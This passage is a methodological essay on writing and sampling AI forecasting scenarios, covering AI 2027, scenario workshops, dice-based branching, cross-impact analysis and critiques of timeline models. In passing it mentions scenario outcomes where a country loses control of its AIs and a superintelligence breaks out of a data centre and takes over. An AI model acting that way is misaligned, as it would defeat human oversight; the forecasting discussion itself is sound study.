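Kokotajlo's favourite argument for the method is that it raises questions nobody has asked. His example is a passage in the 2021 story on what he called "chatbot class consciousness". Once he had written a year in which hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, he had to consider that many users would ask the chatbots what they felt and thought. Companies might train the chatbots to give official answers, but users would find these boring and look for ways round them. He told Collier that he only thought of the question when he reached that part of the story.

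He also told her that trying to write some ideas down reveals plot holes that can't be fixed. The AI 2027 team ran into this with its hopeful ending. In the published version, a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough to make the AIs safe. According to Lifland, the team spent a while trying to write a better ending that would still work if the problem took much longer, but every version needed governments to behave in ways the team found unrealistic. He thought this was valuable to learn. However, the fact that a few writers couldn't imagine a realistic version doesn't prove that such an outcome is impossible.

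Another claim is that stories make disagreements concrete. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress may mean different things by those words, but two people with dated stories can look for the point where their stories diverge. *A History of the Future*, which Rudolf Laine published on his blog No Set Gauge, led to an exchange in which a vague dispute about how much superhuman AI would change became a dispute about doubling times. In the story, robotic factories on Mars are growing at a rate that would cover the planet by 2055. A reader calculated that factories starting from one square mile would need about 26 doublings to cover Mars's 55 million square miles, so the date makes sense if they double about once a year. The reader thought that rate was reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, but expected AIs to invent factories that could double in a week or less, as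 algae can.

The lie detectors came from one of the AI 2027 war games. A player asked whether very capable AIs could build a machine that reliably tells whether a person is lying, and the others thought they probably could. Two rival governments could then test each other's leaders every day for treaty violations, which made possible a treaty that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The president also used the machine to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team hadn't been thinking about this before.

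All these reports come from people who already liked the method, and none of them compared it with another way of spending the same months. The lie detectors are perhaps the most impressive example, since one invention had both a very good and a very bad use. But the idea came from a room full of players, and someone writing alone might never have had it.

### A workshop for other writers

A workshop that Kokotajlo and Lifland organised in early 2024, as work on AI 2027 began, provides some evidence from outside the team. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) reprints the workshop's instructions. "romeo" is the forum name of Romeo Dean, who took part in the workshop and later wrote AI 2027's forecasts of computing power and security.

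Participants had two hours to write a scenario in five stages. They first estimated the median or most likely year for artificial superintelligence to arrive, then imagined what the world would look like if it arrived that year. The first stage started in the present, and the last described the arrival of superintelligence or explained why nobody would build it by 2074. Participants chose how much time each stage covered, so someone who expected a sudden change could spend one stage on a decade and three on a single year.

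The instructions included a test for whether a story was good enough. The writer imagines a critic who complains that the story makes too many unjustified assumptions, and asks what change, other than removing content, would make it more plausible. If the critic can't suggest one, the story passes.

The test is a good reply to people who dismiss a scenario merely because it is specific, but it can't detect a story in which too little happens. Adding an unlikely event makes a story less plausible, so the imaginary critic will never ask for one. The workshop also relaxed Kokotajlo's earlier rule against writing towards an ending. Participants started with a target year in mind, although the instructions allowed them to miss it.

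After the writing session, participants reviewed and revised their stories in groups of three. They discussed when they would expect superintelligence if they saw one person's story come true up to a given stage, and how likely they would then consider a loss of human control or a good future. Answering these conditional probability questions can reveal that two people agree about the next five years but draw opposite conclusions from them.

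Twenty-three people answered a feedback survey, and nearly all said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. But Lifland thought the event had mostly got people to do something they already wanted to do. The survey measured satisfaction among people who had chosen to come, so we can't use it to judge whether their forecasts improved.

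Dean and a fellow organiser later ran a version for a student group. Participants read and discussed for two hours, then alternated between writing and talking for four. The organisers dropped the probability questions, which they considered an improvement, and had everyone forecast seven AI benchmarks instead. Afterwards they thought three benchmarks would have been enough.

### What other authors claim for their stories

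AI 2027 offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. A few months after publication, Kokotajlo said the team had received about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. He judged them above all on plausibility. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, a speech by the Pope brought about global governance. He marked both down, though he conceded that either might happen. He may well have been right, but plausibility depends on who is judging, and here the judges had written the scenario that the entries were supposed to challenge.

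The AI Futures Project gave Laine's *A History of the Future* as an example of work that would meet its standard. It covers 2025 to 2040 in three parts, and Laine introduces it on No Set Gauge as an account of how things might go if current trends in AI continue. That is a weaker claim than a best guess, because it leaves open whether the trends will continue. He also says he made the story extremely specific on purpose.

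Dean makes a stronger claim for *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, calling it his "mainline" scenario and "a very central story" of what he expects. He wrote it on three Sundays and published it unpolished, partly to encourage others to do the same. He projected a few trends, such as AI companies' revenue, on a whiteboard, marked the milestones, guessed what AIs could do at each one, and repeated this until the AIs had fully automated coding. By the time he posted the story, he had changed his mind about some of it. He had set China's progress in chip-making machinery at about his median, but after talking to experts he thought it was faster than he would expect.

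In 2032 the story splits into two branches, depending on how quickly AI improves after that milestone. Dean suggests that other writers take the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own estimates and write a branch for each, a simple way to show a range without sampling. The contrast between branches can mislead readers, though. In his fast branch the United States wins the race but loses control of its AIs, while in the slow one China wins and keeps control. Dean had to explain that he doesn't think China is any better at controlling AI. The outcomes differ because a fast transition favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, but also leaves less time to make the AIs safe.

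A narrative that follows the most likely path can leave out much worse outcomes, as the ending of the slow branch does. China's leaders, who control a superintelligence, let other countries keep their land, ban torture and slavery, and give away a small share of the galaxies they settle. romeo describes this as roughly his modal view of what they would do with such power. In a note, he also quotes Kokotajlo, who agreed that it might be the most likely outcome but was "quite worried about much worse outcomes".

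In June 2025, three other writers answered AI 2027's call with a "medium" scenario, in which AI changes society a great deal but never becomes superintelligent. Their AIs stop at about the level of a very capable person because anything smarter would need far more computing power than anyone can supply. The writers said they wanted to illustrate a plausible future so that people could prepare for its dangers, not to predict the future exactly. They expected to be wrong about details and very probably about larger matters too. Given that aim, showing that another path is more likely would not refute them.

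### AI 2040 and the recommended path

The AI 2027 team had promised to follow up with policy recommendations. In 2025, Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that these would come with a story showing what carrying them out would look like, which the team meant to add to AI 2027 as another branch. The story appeared in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the classification romeo uses, Plan A means that the United States and China agree to slow down. Under Plan B, the United States tries to hold China back so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Plan C relies on the leading company to use up its lead on safety, and under Plan D the companies are unwilling to slow down at all.

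The argument for presenting a policy as a story is called scenario scrutiny. An author who has to write out what each government and company does, year after year, will notice when the plan depends on somebody acting out of character. A policy paper, by contrast, can call for "international coordination" without describing how it would happen. For example, while writing AI 2027, the authors abandoned versions of a safer ending that they could not make believable.

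The critique of *AI 2040* is that it is selectively optimistic. An author who wants a plan to succeed can be realistic about everything except the few steps where the plan needs luck. Because *AI 2040* recommends a plan, it can fairly assume that governments adopt it. But it can't choose what happens afterwards, such as whether one side cheats, whether inspectors catch it, and whether the next president keeps the agreement. For these steps, it should give an honest estimate of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

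Even an author who chose the most likely outcome at each of those steps could make the plan look safer than it is. For example, an agreement with a 7% chance of collapsing each year would survive from 2030 to 2040 in such a story, although its chance of lasting those ten years is 48%.

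## How to sample branches with stated probabilities

A writer who samples would roll dice for each year to decide whether that agreement survives. In about half of her paths it lasts until 2040. In the others it collapses, in different years, and she has to work out who broke it and why. Rolling dice prevents her from favoring the plan where she would be tempted to. However, she has to assign a probability to every branch, which takes most of the effort.

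### The procedure

The writer first picks the variables she wants to follow, a time step, and the possible outcomes for each variable. The outcomes must exclude one another and their probabilities must add up to 100%, so most lists need an entry for "something else". She then works through the periods in order:

1. Write down the probability of each outcome, given everything that has happened on the path so far.
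2. Draw a random number and read off the outcome.
3. Record both the number and the outcome.
4. Write that period of the story, including the reasons for what happened.
5. Revise the probabilities in light of the result, and move on to the next period.

If one variable can affect another within the same period, she draws the cause first. For a second path, she goes back to the starting date and uses new random numbers.

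### An example to 2030

Suppose a forecaster follows three variables year by year from 2027 to 2030. All the numbers are invented. A "major incident" is one in which an AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage, and "regulation" is a national law that requires a licence to train the largest models.

| Variable, in the order of the draws | Probability in each year |
|---|---|
| Fast progress (otherwise slow) | 50% in 2027; later 70% after a fast year and 30% after a slow one; always 30% if the law is already in force when the year begins |
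| Major incident | 30% |
| Regulation | 20% if the path has had no incident so far, 50% if it has had one; the law then stays in force |

The forecaster can take random numbers from the decimals of pi, read in pairs: 14, 15, 92 and so on. Each pair is a number from 00 to 99, and an event with a 30% chance happens if the number is below 30. Any reader can check these numbers, and nobody can redraw them. Each year uses three numbers, so the first 36 pairs produce three paths. Once the law is in force, the forecaster skips the number for regulation.

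| Year | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14 fast, 15 incident, 92 no law | 38 fast, 32 no incident, 79 no law | 10 fast, 58 no incident, 20 no law |
| 2028 | 65 fast, 35 no incident, 89 no law | 50 fast, 28 incident, 84 no law | 97 slow, 49 no incident, 44 no law |
| 2029 | 79 slow, 32 no incident, 38 law | 19 fast, 71 no incident, 69 no law | 59 slow, 23 incident, 07 law |
| 2030 | 46 slow, 26 incident | 39 fast, 93 no incident, 75 no law | 81 slow, 64 no incident |

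On path 1, the law arrives two years after the incident that made it likely, in a year when progress has already slowed. The writer needs a reason for the delay, perhaps an election or a long court case, and has to explain how a second incident could happen in the first full year under the law. On path 2, the legislature has an even chance of acting in each of three years and never does, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening. Path 3 is the simplest story, with an incident and a law in the same year.

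A writer who always chose the more likely outcome would include neither an incident nor a law, although adding up all the paths gives a 76% chance of at least one incident by the end of 2030 and an 81% chance of a law.

### What an event does to the later odds

In the example, an incident makes a law more likely but leaves the chance of another incident at 30%. Leaving it there is right only if 30% is a known rate, like the bias of a coin. Suppose instead the forecaster thinks AI systems are either dangerous, with a 50% chance of an incident each year, or fairly safe, with a 10% chance, and considers the two equally likely. Her figure for 2027 is still 30%. If there is an incident in 2027, the dangerous case becomes five times as likely as the safe one, and her figure for 2028 should rise to 43%. If there is no incident in 2027, it should drop to 24%.

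She can get the same effect with less arithmetic by tossing a coin at the start of each path to decide which case it describes, then keeping that rate until 2030. The share of paths with no incident rises from 24% to 36%, and the share with three or four rises from 8% to 16%. A forecaster who doesn't know a fixed fact should draw it once per path. If she draws it again every year, good and bad luck average out within each path, and extreme paths become too rare.

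### How many paths a reader needs

All three paths above contain an incident. Under the stated odds, this happens in 44% of samples of three paths, but someone who saw only these three might conclude that an incident is inevitable. A single path can show that a sequence of events is coherent and what people would have to do for it to happen, but it gives almost no information about which of those events would recur on the next path.

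According to *Resources for Part II*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a story's outcome may be easier to predict than its path, because many paths can lead to the same outcome. A writer can check such a claim with an ensemble. In the example, no complete path has a probability above 1.7%, yet four in five end with a law. But the check only covers what follows from the stated odds. If the writer has built the outcome into those odds, every path will lead to it.

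The chance that n draws all miss a branch with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the branch at least once, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p for small p.

| Probability of the branch | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures apply to one branch at a time. If the forecaster cares about five separate 5% branches, 59 draws have only about a 78% chance of including all five. Estimating a branch's probability also takes more draws than seeing the branch once. The share of paths that end with a law will typically miss the true 81% by about 12 percentage points with 10 paths and by about 4 with 100.

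Fifty-nine stories are too many to write or read, but a spreadsheet can draw the paths in a moment. The writer can generate a few hundred paths as bare lists of events, report how often each event occurs, and turn three or four of the lists into prose. She should decide beforehand which ones, for instance the first three, because if she looks through the lists first, she will probably pick the most dramatic.

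### Rare branches that matter

Stratified draws make a small ensemble more representative. An incident in 2027 has a 30% chance, so it should occur in six of 20 paths, but ordinary draws will often put it in four or eight. The writer can instead assign an incident to exactly six paths, then draw all later events at random in all 20.

She can also give a rare branch more paths than its probability justifies, as long as she weights the paths to correct for this. Suppose a worldwide ban on training large models has a 5% chance. In 20 ordinary draws, it would appear once on average, and 36% of the time it would not appear at all. A government that wants to understand such a ban could put it in 10 of the 20 paths. Each of those paths then gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and each of the others gets 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

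If a trade war follows in six of the 10 paths with a ban and in one of the 10 without, the raw share is 7 in 20, or 35%. The correct estimate is the weighted share, (6 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/20 = 12.5%. This estimate is imprecise, because one more trade war among the paths without a ban would raise it by 9.5 points. Readers of 20 stories, half of them about a ban, will also find it hard to remember that the ban has only a 5% probability, so each story's weight should appear at the top.

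### Which branches deserve a draw

A forecaster can't estimate the probability of every event. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested a method for choosing which events to forecast, which it calls "conditional trees". Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent track records. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which earlier events would change that probability a lot. They used the answers to write 75 forecasting questions.

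Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event, and said how their view of extinction would change if it happened and if it did not. These answers determine the event's value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the question. In a simplified version, suppose she puts the final outcome at 10%. If an event has even odds, and she would move to 14% if it happened and 6% if it did not, its value is 4 points. If an event has a 1% chance and would move her to 60%, its value is only about 1 point, because it will almost certainly not happen.

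FRI compared 13 of its new questions with the 10 existing AI questions with the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. The best new question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, reached 6.3% of the maximum possible score, while the best existing one reached 0.3%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

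These results are early because they come from only eight forecasters. The comparison was also fairly easy to win, since people often choose popular questions because the events themselves matter, and the platforms don't look for questions that bear on extinction. Even so, the idea transfers well to scenarios. A writer can estimate how much each candidate branch would change the rest of the story, multiply that by the branch's probability, and draw only for the few branches that score highest. A story about employment would need different branches from one about extinction.

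The amount of work is a drawback. FRI ran more than 20 interviews, and it suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future work. It also asked for events with at least a 10% chance, sometimes conditional on an earlier event in the tree. That threshold suits a small ensemble, since a 10% branch will probably appear in at least one of 29 paths, but it excludes rare shocks, which are a main reason to sample.

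One of FRI's findings also shows why a writer may need two draws where one seems enough. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI first produced a "warning shot", a serious but limited disaster. A reader of the study found this surprising, because a disaster could also frighten governments into acting. A disaster raises the estimated risk because it is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also lower the risk by causing political action. If the writer draws separately for the political response, the ensemble will contain some paths where governments act after the disaster and some where they don't.

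### An AI story written with dice

*AI 2027* and *What 2026 looks like* follow paths their authors chose, but Kokotajlo, the lead author of both, had already tried random draws. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists dozens of developments, from new study drugs to a world war, that might happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can do. With Asya Bergal, he made a web page where the user enters a probability for each development and presses a button to get a random future.

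The button treats all the developments as independent, which they are not. Kokotajlo therefore recommended using it in stages. The user enters probabilities for the next five years, presses the button, revises the probabilities in light of the result, and presses it again for the five years after that. A separate random number determines whether AGI arrives in each year.

He used this procedure to write a story. He first drew six developments for 2020 to 2025, including much cheaper computing power, better prediction tools, widespread automation of jobs, and a growing advantage for organisations that defend themselves against spies. He then rolled dice for the date of AGI and got 2029. He adjusted the odds for 2025 to 2030 to fit both the first five years and that date, and drew nine more developments.

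A writer can validly adjust earlier events to fit a later one, because they can draw events in any order as long as each probability takes account of every result so far. For example, a war that would delay AGI by a decade is less likely on a path where AGI arrives in 2029.

The advantage for defenders had a large effect on the plot. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the leading model drives much of what follows. In the 2020 story, nothing leaks between the two leading companies, so one of them gets AGI with a four-month lead. The same author might well have reached that world without dice, but because he drew it, he had to take it seriously for ten years of the story. He drew only the developments. He then wrote how he thought AGI would come about given those developments, and left the struggle afterwards unresolved.

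### Unwelcome results

Because the button can produce contradictory developments, Kokotajlo suggested redoing any future that "seems silly", or tossing a coin between two results that clash. This is a reasonable fix for a crude tool, but making a habit of redoing silly-looking futures is dangerous because surprising results also tend to look silly.

On path 3 in the example, the number drawn for regulation in 2027 was 20, and the law would have passed at 19 or less. A writer who had hoped for an early law might want to draw again. If she redraws once whenever the law fails, its chance in a quiet year rises from 20% to 36%. If she finds incidents implausible and redraws once whenever one comes up, their chance falls from 30% to 9%. Either way, her published odds would no longer describe her paths, and readers couldn't tell.

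When a result seems impossible, a probability is usually wrong. The writer should correct it, state the new value, and resample every path, including the ones she liked. Kokotajlo did something like this when his futures came out "too crazy" and he concluded that his probabilities were too high. This correction needs some care, because a typical path contains more surprises than most people would put into a story. The writer could count the surprises in each path and check whether recent five-year periods had fewer.

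She can remove the temptation by committing to a list of random numbers before she starts, such as the decimals of pi, and by publishing the odds and the numbers with the story. This also gives her an answer to the critics Lifland worried about on AXRP. If they call an event absurd, she can point out that she gave it a 3% chance and the random number selected it.

### People and language models make poor dice

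Without the random numbers, the writer would have to imagine a random future. Kokotajlo suspected that if he did this after writing down odds for a list of developments, the result would not follow those odds. This was one of his reasons for building the button.

People who make up a series of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often. Twenty real tosses have a 77% chance of including a run of at least four identical results, but an invented series often has none. A scenario writer with the same habit would space crises too evenly. In the worked example, 22% of paths have incidents in two consecutive years, which she would probably take for a mistake.

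Companies train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, which tends to narrow the range of answers. A writer who asks such a model for a random future ten times may get ten versions of one story. Making the model's word choice more random varies the wording, but it doesn't ensure that events turn up as often as a good forecaster would expect.

Verbalized sampling, a prompting technique from 2025, is meant to recover some of the lost variety. The user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each, so the model has to list less likely ones too. A scenario writer could ask for five ways the next year might go, add a sixth entry for everything else, and correct the model's rough probabilities. The writer could then use a random number from another source to pick an entry, instead of relying on the model to choose at random.

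The stated odds still need checking, for example by having the model write 100 separate continuations of the same story and counting how many include each event. If the model gives an event a 5% chance when asked but none of the 100 stories include it, the stories don't follow the odds, because sampling at 5% would leave the event out of all 100 less than 1% of the time.

### Drawing futures by hand

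A simpler way to make an ensemble is to draw it on a graph. The blogger dynomight did this in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (2025), using time-horizon estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Dynomight plotted past time horizons at 80% success, scribbled 50 plausible continuations by hand, and counted how many had reached certain levels by each year.

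| Time horizon | Median date | 90th percentile | Curves that reach it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| 1 year | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| 10 years | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

The percentile dates in this table must describe only the curves that reach a ten-year horizon by 2050. If 46% of the curves have not reached it by then, the 90th percentile of all 50 can't be 2045. With all 50 included, the median date falls after 2045, not in 2037. Leaving out paths that never reach the event is an easy mistake with any ensemble that contains them, and it always makes the event look closer.

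Each scribble is a whole path, so it already includes how each year depends on earlier ones. Someone who believes a slow year would probably lead to another slow year draws a curve that stays flat for a while. dynomight also values the exercise because it makes every assumption visible.

A commenter objected that the method only converts a probability one already has into lines and then back into a probability, losing some information. On this view, someone who already thinks the trend has a 40% chance of continuing doesn't need to draw 20 curves to say so. One defender of the method accepted this description, but found it easier to imagine one possible future than to state the chance of reaching a given level by a given year. That seems a good reason to draw curves, since a trend could take too many shapes for anyone to list odds for each. It seems a weaker reason for a yes-or-no event,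 such as whether a law passes, because a person can state that probability directly.

Another reader noticed a bias that rolling dice would avoid. Once a person has drawn one curve for very fast progress, she sees little point in drawing ten more almost on top of it, even if she thinks the probability lies there. She spreads her curves across the range of possibilities instead, which gives the extremes too much weight. She could reduce the problem by drawing fewer curves and writing a weight next to each.

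### Games as a source of paths

A strategy game produces a path that no single author controls. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed tree of AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then resolves all the actions together. Running scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power influence the results, but much depends on the facilitator's judgement.

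Forty-three independent random draws would have at least a 95% chance of including any given branch with a probability of 7% or more. The 43 games are much weaker evidence, because the same three people helped to design the game, ran every session, regularly exchanged lessons, and wrote the review. They also filled in a written record for only 17 of the games. They acknowledge all this, and warn that facilitators can push the story in particular directions.

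In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game to produce this outcome unless governments act early, so its frequency in the game is not evidence of how often to expect it in reality. How players respond once companies are ahead is more useful. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and the policies they wrote were mostly reactions to harm that had already happened.

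A scenario writer can combine human players with random rolls. In a game like the AI 2027 team's exercises, players supply moves the writer would not have thought of. If the facilitator stated the odds of success for each contested move and rolled for it, the results of those moves would no longer depend on one person's sense of a good story. The players' choices of move would still have no stated probability, so the finished game could supply branches for an ensemble but would not be a fair draw from one.

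### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters worked on random play-outs long before anyone used them for AI timelines. Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published an early version of cross-impact analysis in 1968. Experts list possible events, give each one an initial probability, and fill in a matrix of how each event would change the chances of the others. The analyst picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, uses the matrix to adjust the probabilities of the remaining events, and continues until every event has an outcome. After many play-outs, the share in which an event happened becomes its revised probability.

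The numbers in the matrix can easily contradict one another. In the worked example, an incident has a 30% chance in 2027, and a law has a 50% chance with an incident and 20% without one. The overall chance of a law in 2027 must then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%, so an expert who separately writes down 40% has given four numbers that can't all be true. The same figures also fix the chance that there was an incident in 2027 if a law passes that year, at (0.3 × 0.5)/0.29, or 52%, so any other number in that cell would be inconsistent.

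Ten events need 90 such judgements. Even if all 90 are consistent with each other, they don't determine the probability of every combination, because a full description of ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 probabilities. The play-outs can also double-count influences if the experts already allowed for the other events when they gave their initial probabilities.

A writer can avoid the contradictions by working through events in a fixed order and stating only the chance of the next event given the path so far. Any set of numbers between 0 and 100% is then consistent, though the numbers may still be wrong. Contradictions can reappear if she also publishes separate forecasts, such as a headline chance of regulation by 2030, without comparing them with her ensemble.

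Cross-impact balance analysis avoids the problem differently, by not using probabilities. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used it in *Polycrisis Core Model* to look for stable states of the world in 2040. They described the world with 11 factors, such as energy, health and type of government, each with three to five possible states, which makes 4.05 million combinations. They then made over 1,800 judgements, on a scale from −3 to 3, of whether each state would promote or inhibit each state of the other factors. For example, they were highly confident that a world where central government has mostly disappeared would also have a fragmented international order, and scored this link 3.

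For each combination, software adds up the influences on every factor and checks whether the factor is already in the state those influences favour most. Only 11 of the 4.05 million combinations passed this check for all 11 factors. Nine of these describe similar forms of authoritarian decline, one describes a general collapse, and one describes a large improvement in human welfare.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues call these 11 the most probable futures, which is more than the method can show. A stable combination would tend to last once the world reached it, but the world in 2040 could easily be in the middle of a change. The team also measures how strongly each stable combination attracts others, by changing every inconsistent combination step by step until it becomes consistent. More than 3 million combinations end in decline and about 10,000 in the good outcome. The good outcome's 0.25% share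 is not its probability, because the count treats all 4.05 million starting points alike, although the world starts from only one of them. Splitting a state into two finer ones would also change the count.

The result is also a set of end states with no account of how the world reaches them, and the team is still looking for routes from the present to the good one. A writer with a sampled ensemble has plenty of routes but may have missed that some end in a world that could not last. She could run the consistency check on the last year of each path. If a path fails, she should keep it and either recheck the odds that produced it or ask what would change next.

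## Simulation models of AI timelines and their link to the story

A forecaster who draws branches by hand needs a probability for every branch. If she builds a simulation model, she instead writes equations for how progress unfolds and gives a range for each number she is unsure of. In each run, a computer draws one value from each range and calculates the resulting date. A run is a sampled path like the ones rolled with dice, except that it usually consists of a few curves and doesn't include events such as new laws or accidents. Several thousand runs make an ensemble, and the spread of their dates is the forecast.

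The AI 2027 team published a model of this kind with the story in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is defined as an AI that the company could run on 5% of its computing power, with 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the story, the company reaches this point in March 2027.

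### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of their two methods starts from METR's time horizons. In early 2025, a leading public model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, with 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need and how fast the horizon was doubling. These were Lifland's inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
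| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None (a fixed value) |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The years are working years of 2,000 hours. The ranges are lognormal, with a long tail of high values.

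The computer also draws the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to doublings that each take 10% longer. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and later ones shrink by 10%, the time for n doublings is

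T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. Here are four possible runs, with the draws invented for illustration:

| Run | First doubling | Later doublings | Horizon needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 months | Equally long | 10 years | 73 months |
| B | 4.5 months | 10% shorter each time | 10 years | 37 months |
| C | 3 months | 10% shorter each time | 1 month | 19 months |
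| D | 8 months | Equally long | 100 years | 157 months |

The simulation adds the time for cost and speed and subtracts the companies' lead. It then speeds up the whole path, because better AIs help with AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms account for half of all progress in the model, and computing power, which doesn't speed up, accounts for the other half, so the wait falls by roughly half. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this model in December, reports that with every input at its median, the old model gave September 2028 with equal doublings and January 2027 with shrinking ones, a difference of 20 months from the choice of curve alone.

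Over all runs, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough, and he also got a median of 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from the date when AIs roughly match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Those tasks are tidier than real work, since they involve little existing code and a program scores every attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

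| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These are medians, in months. They add up to 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, but when distributions are skewed, the sum of their medians isn't the median of the total, so the simulation draws a value for every gap and adds the draws. It also correlates the draws, because if one gap proves hard to close, the others probably will too. Independent draws would make the spread of dates too narrow.

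Much of this is guesswork, as the authors acknowledge. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that removing automatic scores would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real tasks are even harder to check, then kept 10% to 50% of the result because earlier gaps would have covered the rest. He asked an AI model to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

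Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. The forecasters who built the models then adjusted for influences outside them, such as geopolitics. Their overall medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch, mostly later than the models' medians.

### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the equations and the code. Titotal objected most to the curve with shrinking doubling times. However many doublings a run needs, the formula above never gives more than T₀/0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon needed, so even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion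 years, the curve would still give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

A Reddit user tried something similar by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which take over 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, so the runs with constant doubling times moved much later. The runs with shrinking doubling times hardly moved, and they produce the peak in mid-2026.

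The limit therefore depends on two numbers, and one of them, the 10% reduction, was fixed without a range or much explanation. The horizon would become infinite after 64 months with a 7% reduction and after 30 months with a 15% reduction.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year.

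Other objections concerned the link between the model and the evidence. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AIs would reach the top level, but the simulation didn't use that curve and drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had set themselves. A graph that the team had shown as AI 2027's forecast of time horizons didn't come from either method.

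### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. The team paid titotal $500, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, and dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. It also confirmed a bug that titotal had pointed out, which largely caused the implausible history. In a typical run, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. The team also corrected faults found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few other improvements. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median for the trend method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

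The authors did not concede the point about shrinking doubling times, and Lifland now thought 45% had been too low. His main argument starts from METR's definition of a task's length as the time people take to do it. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, however long, has an infinite 80% horizon. If such an AI can exist, the trend must at some point grow faster than an exponential, since an exponential never reaches infinity.

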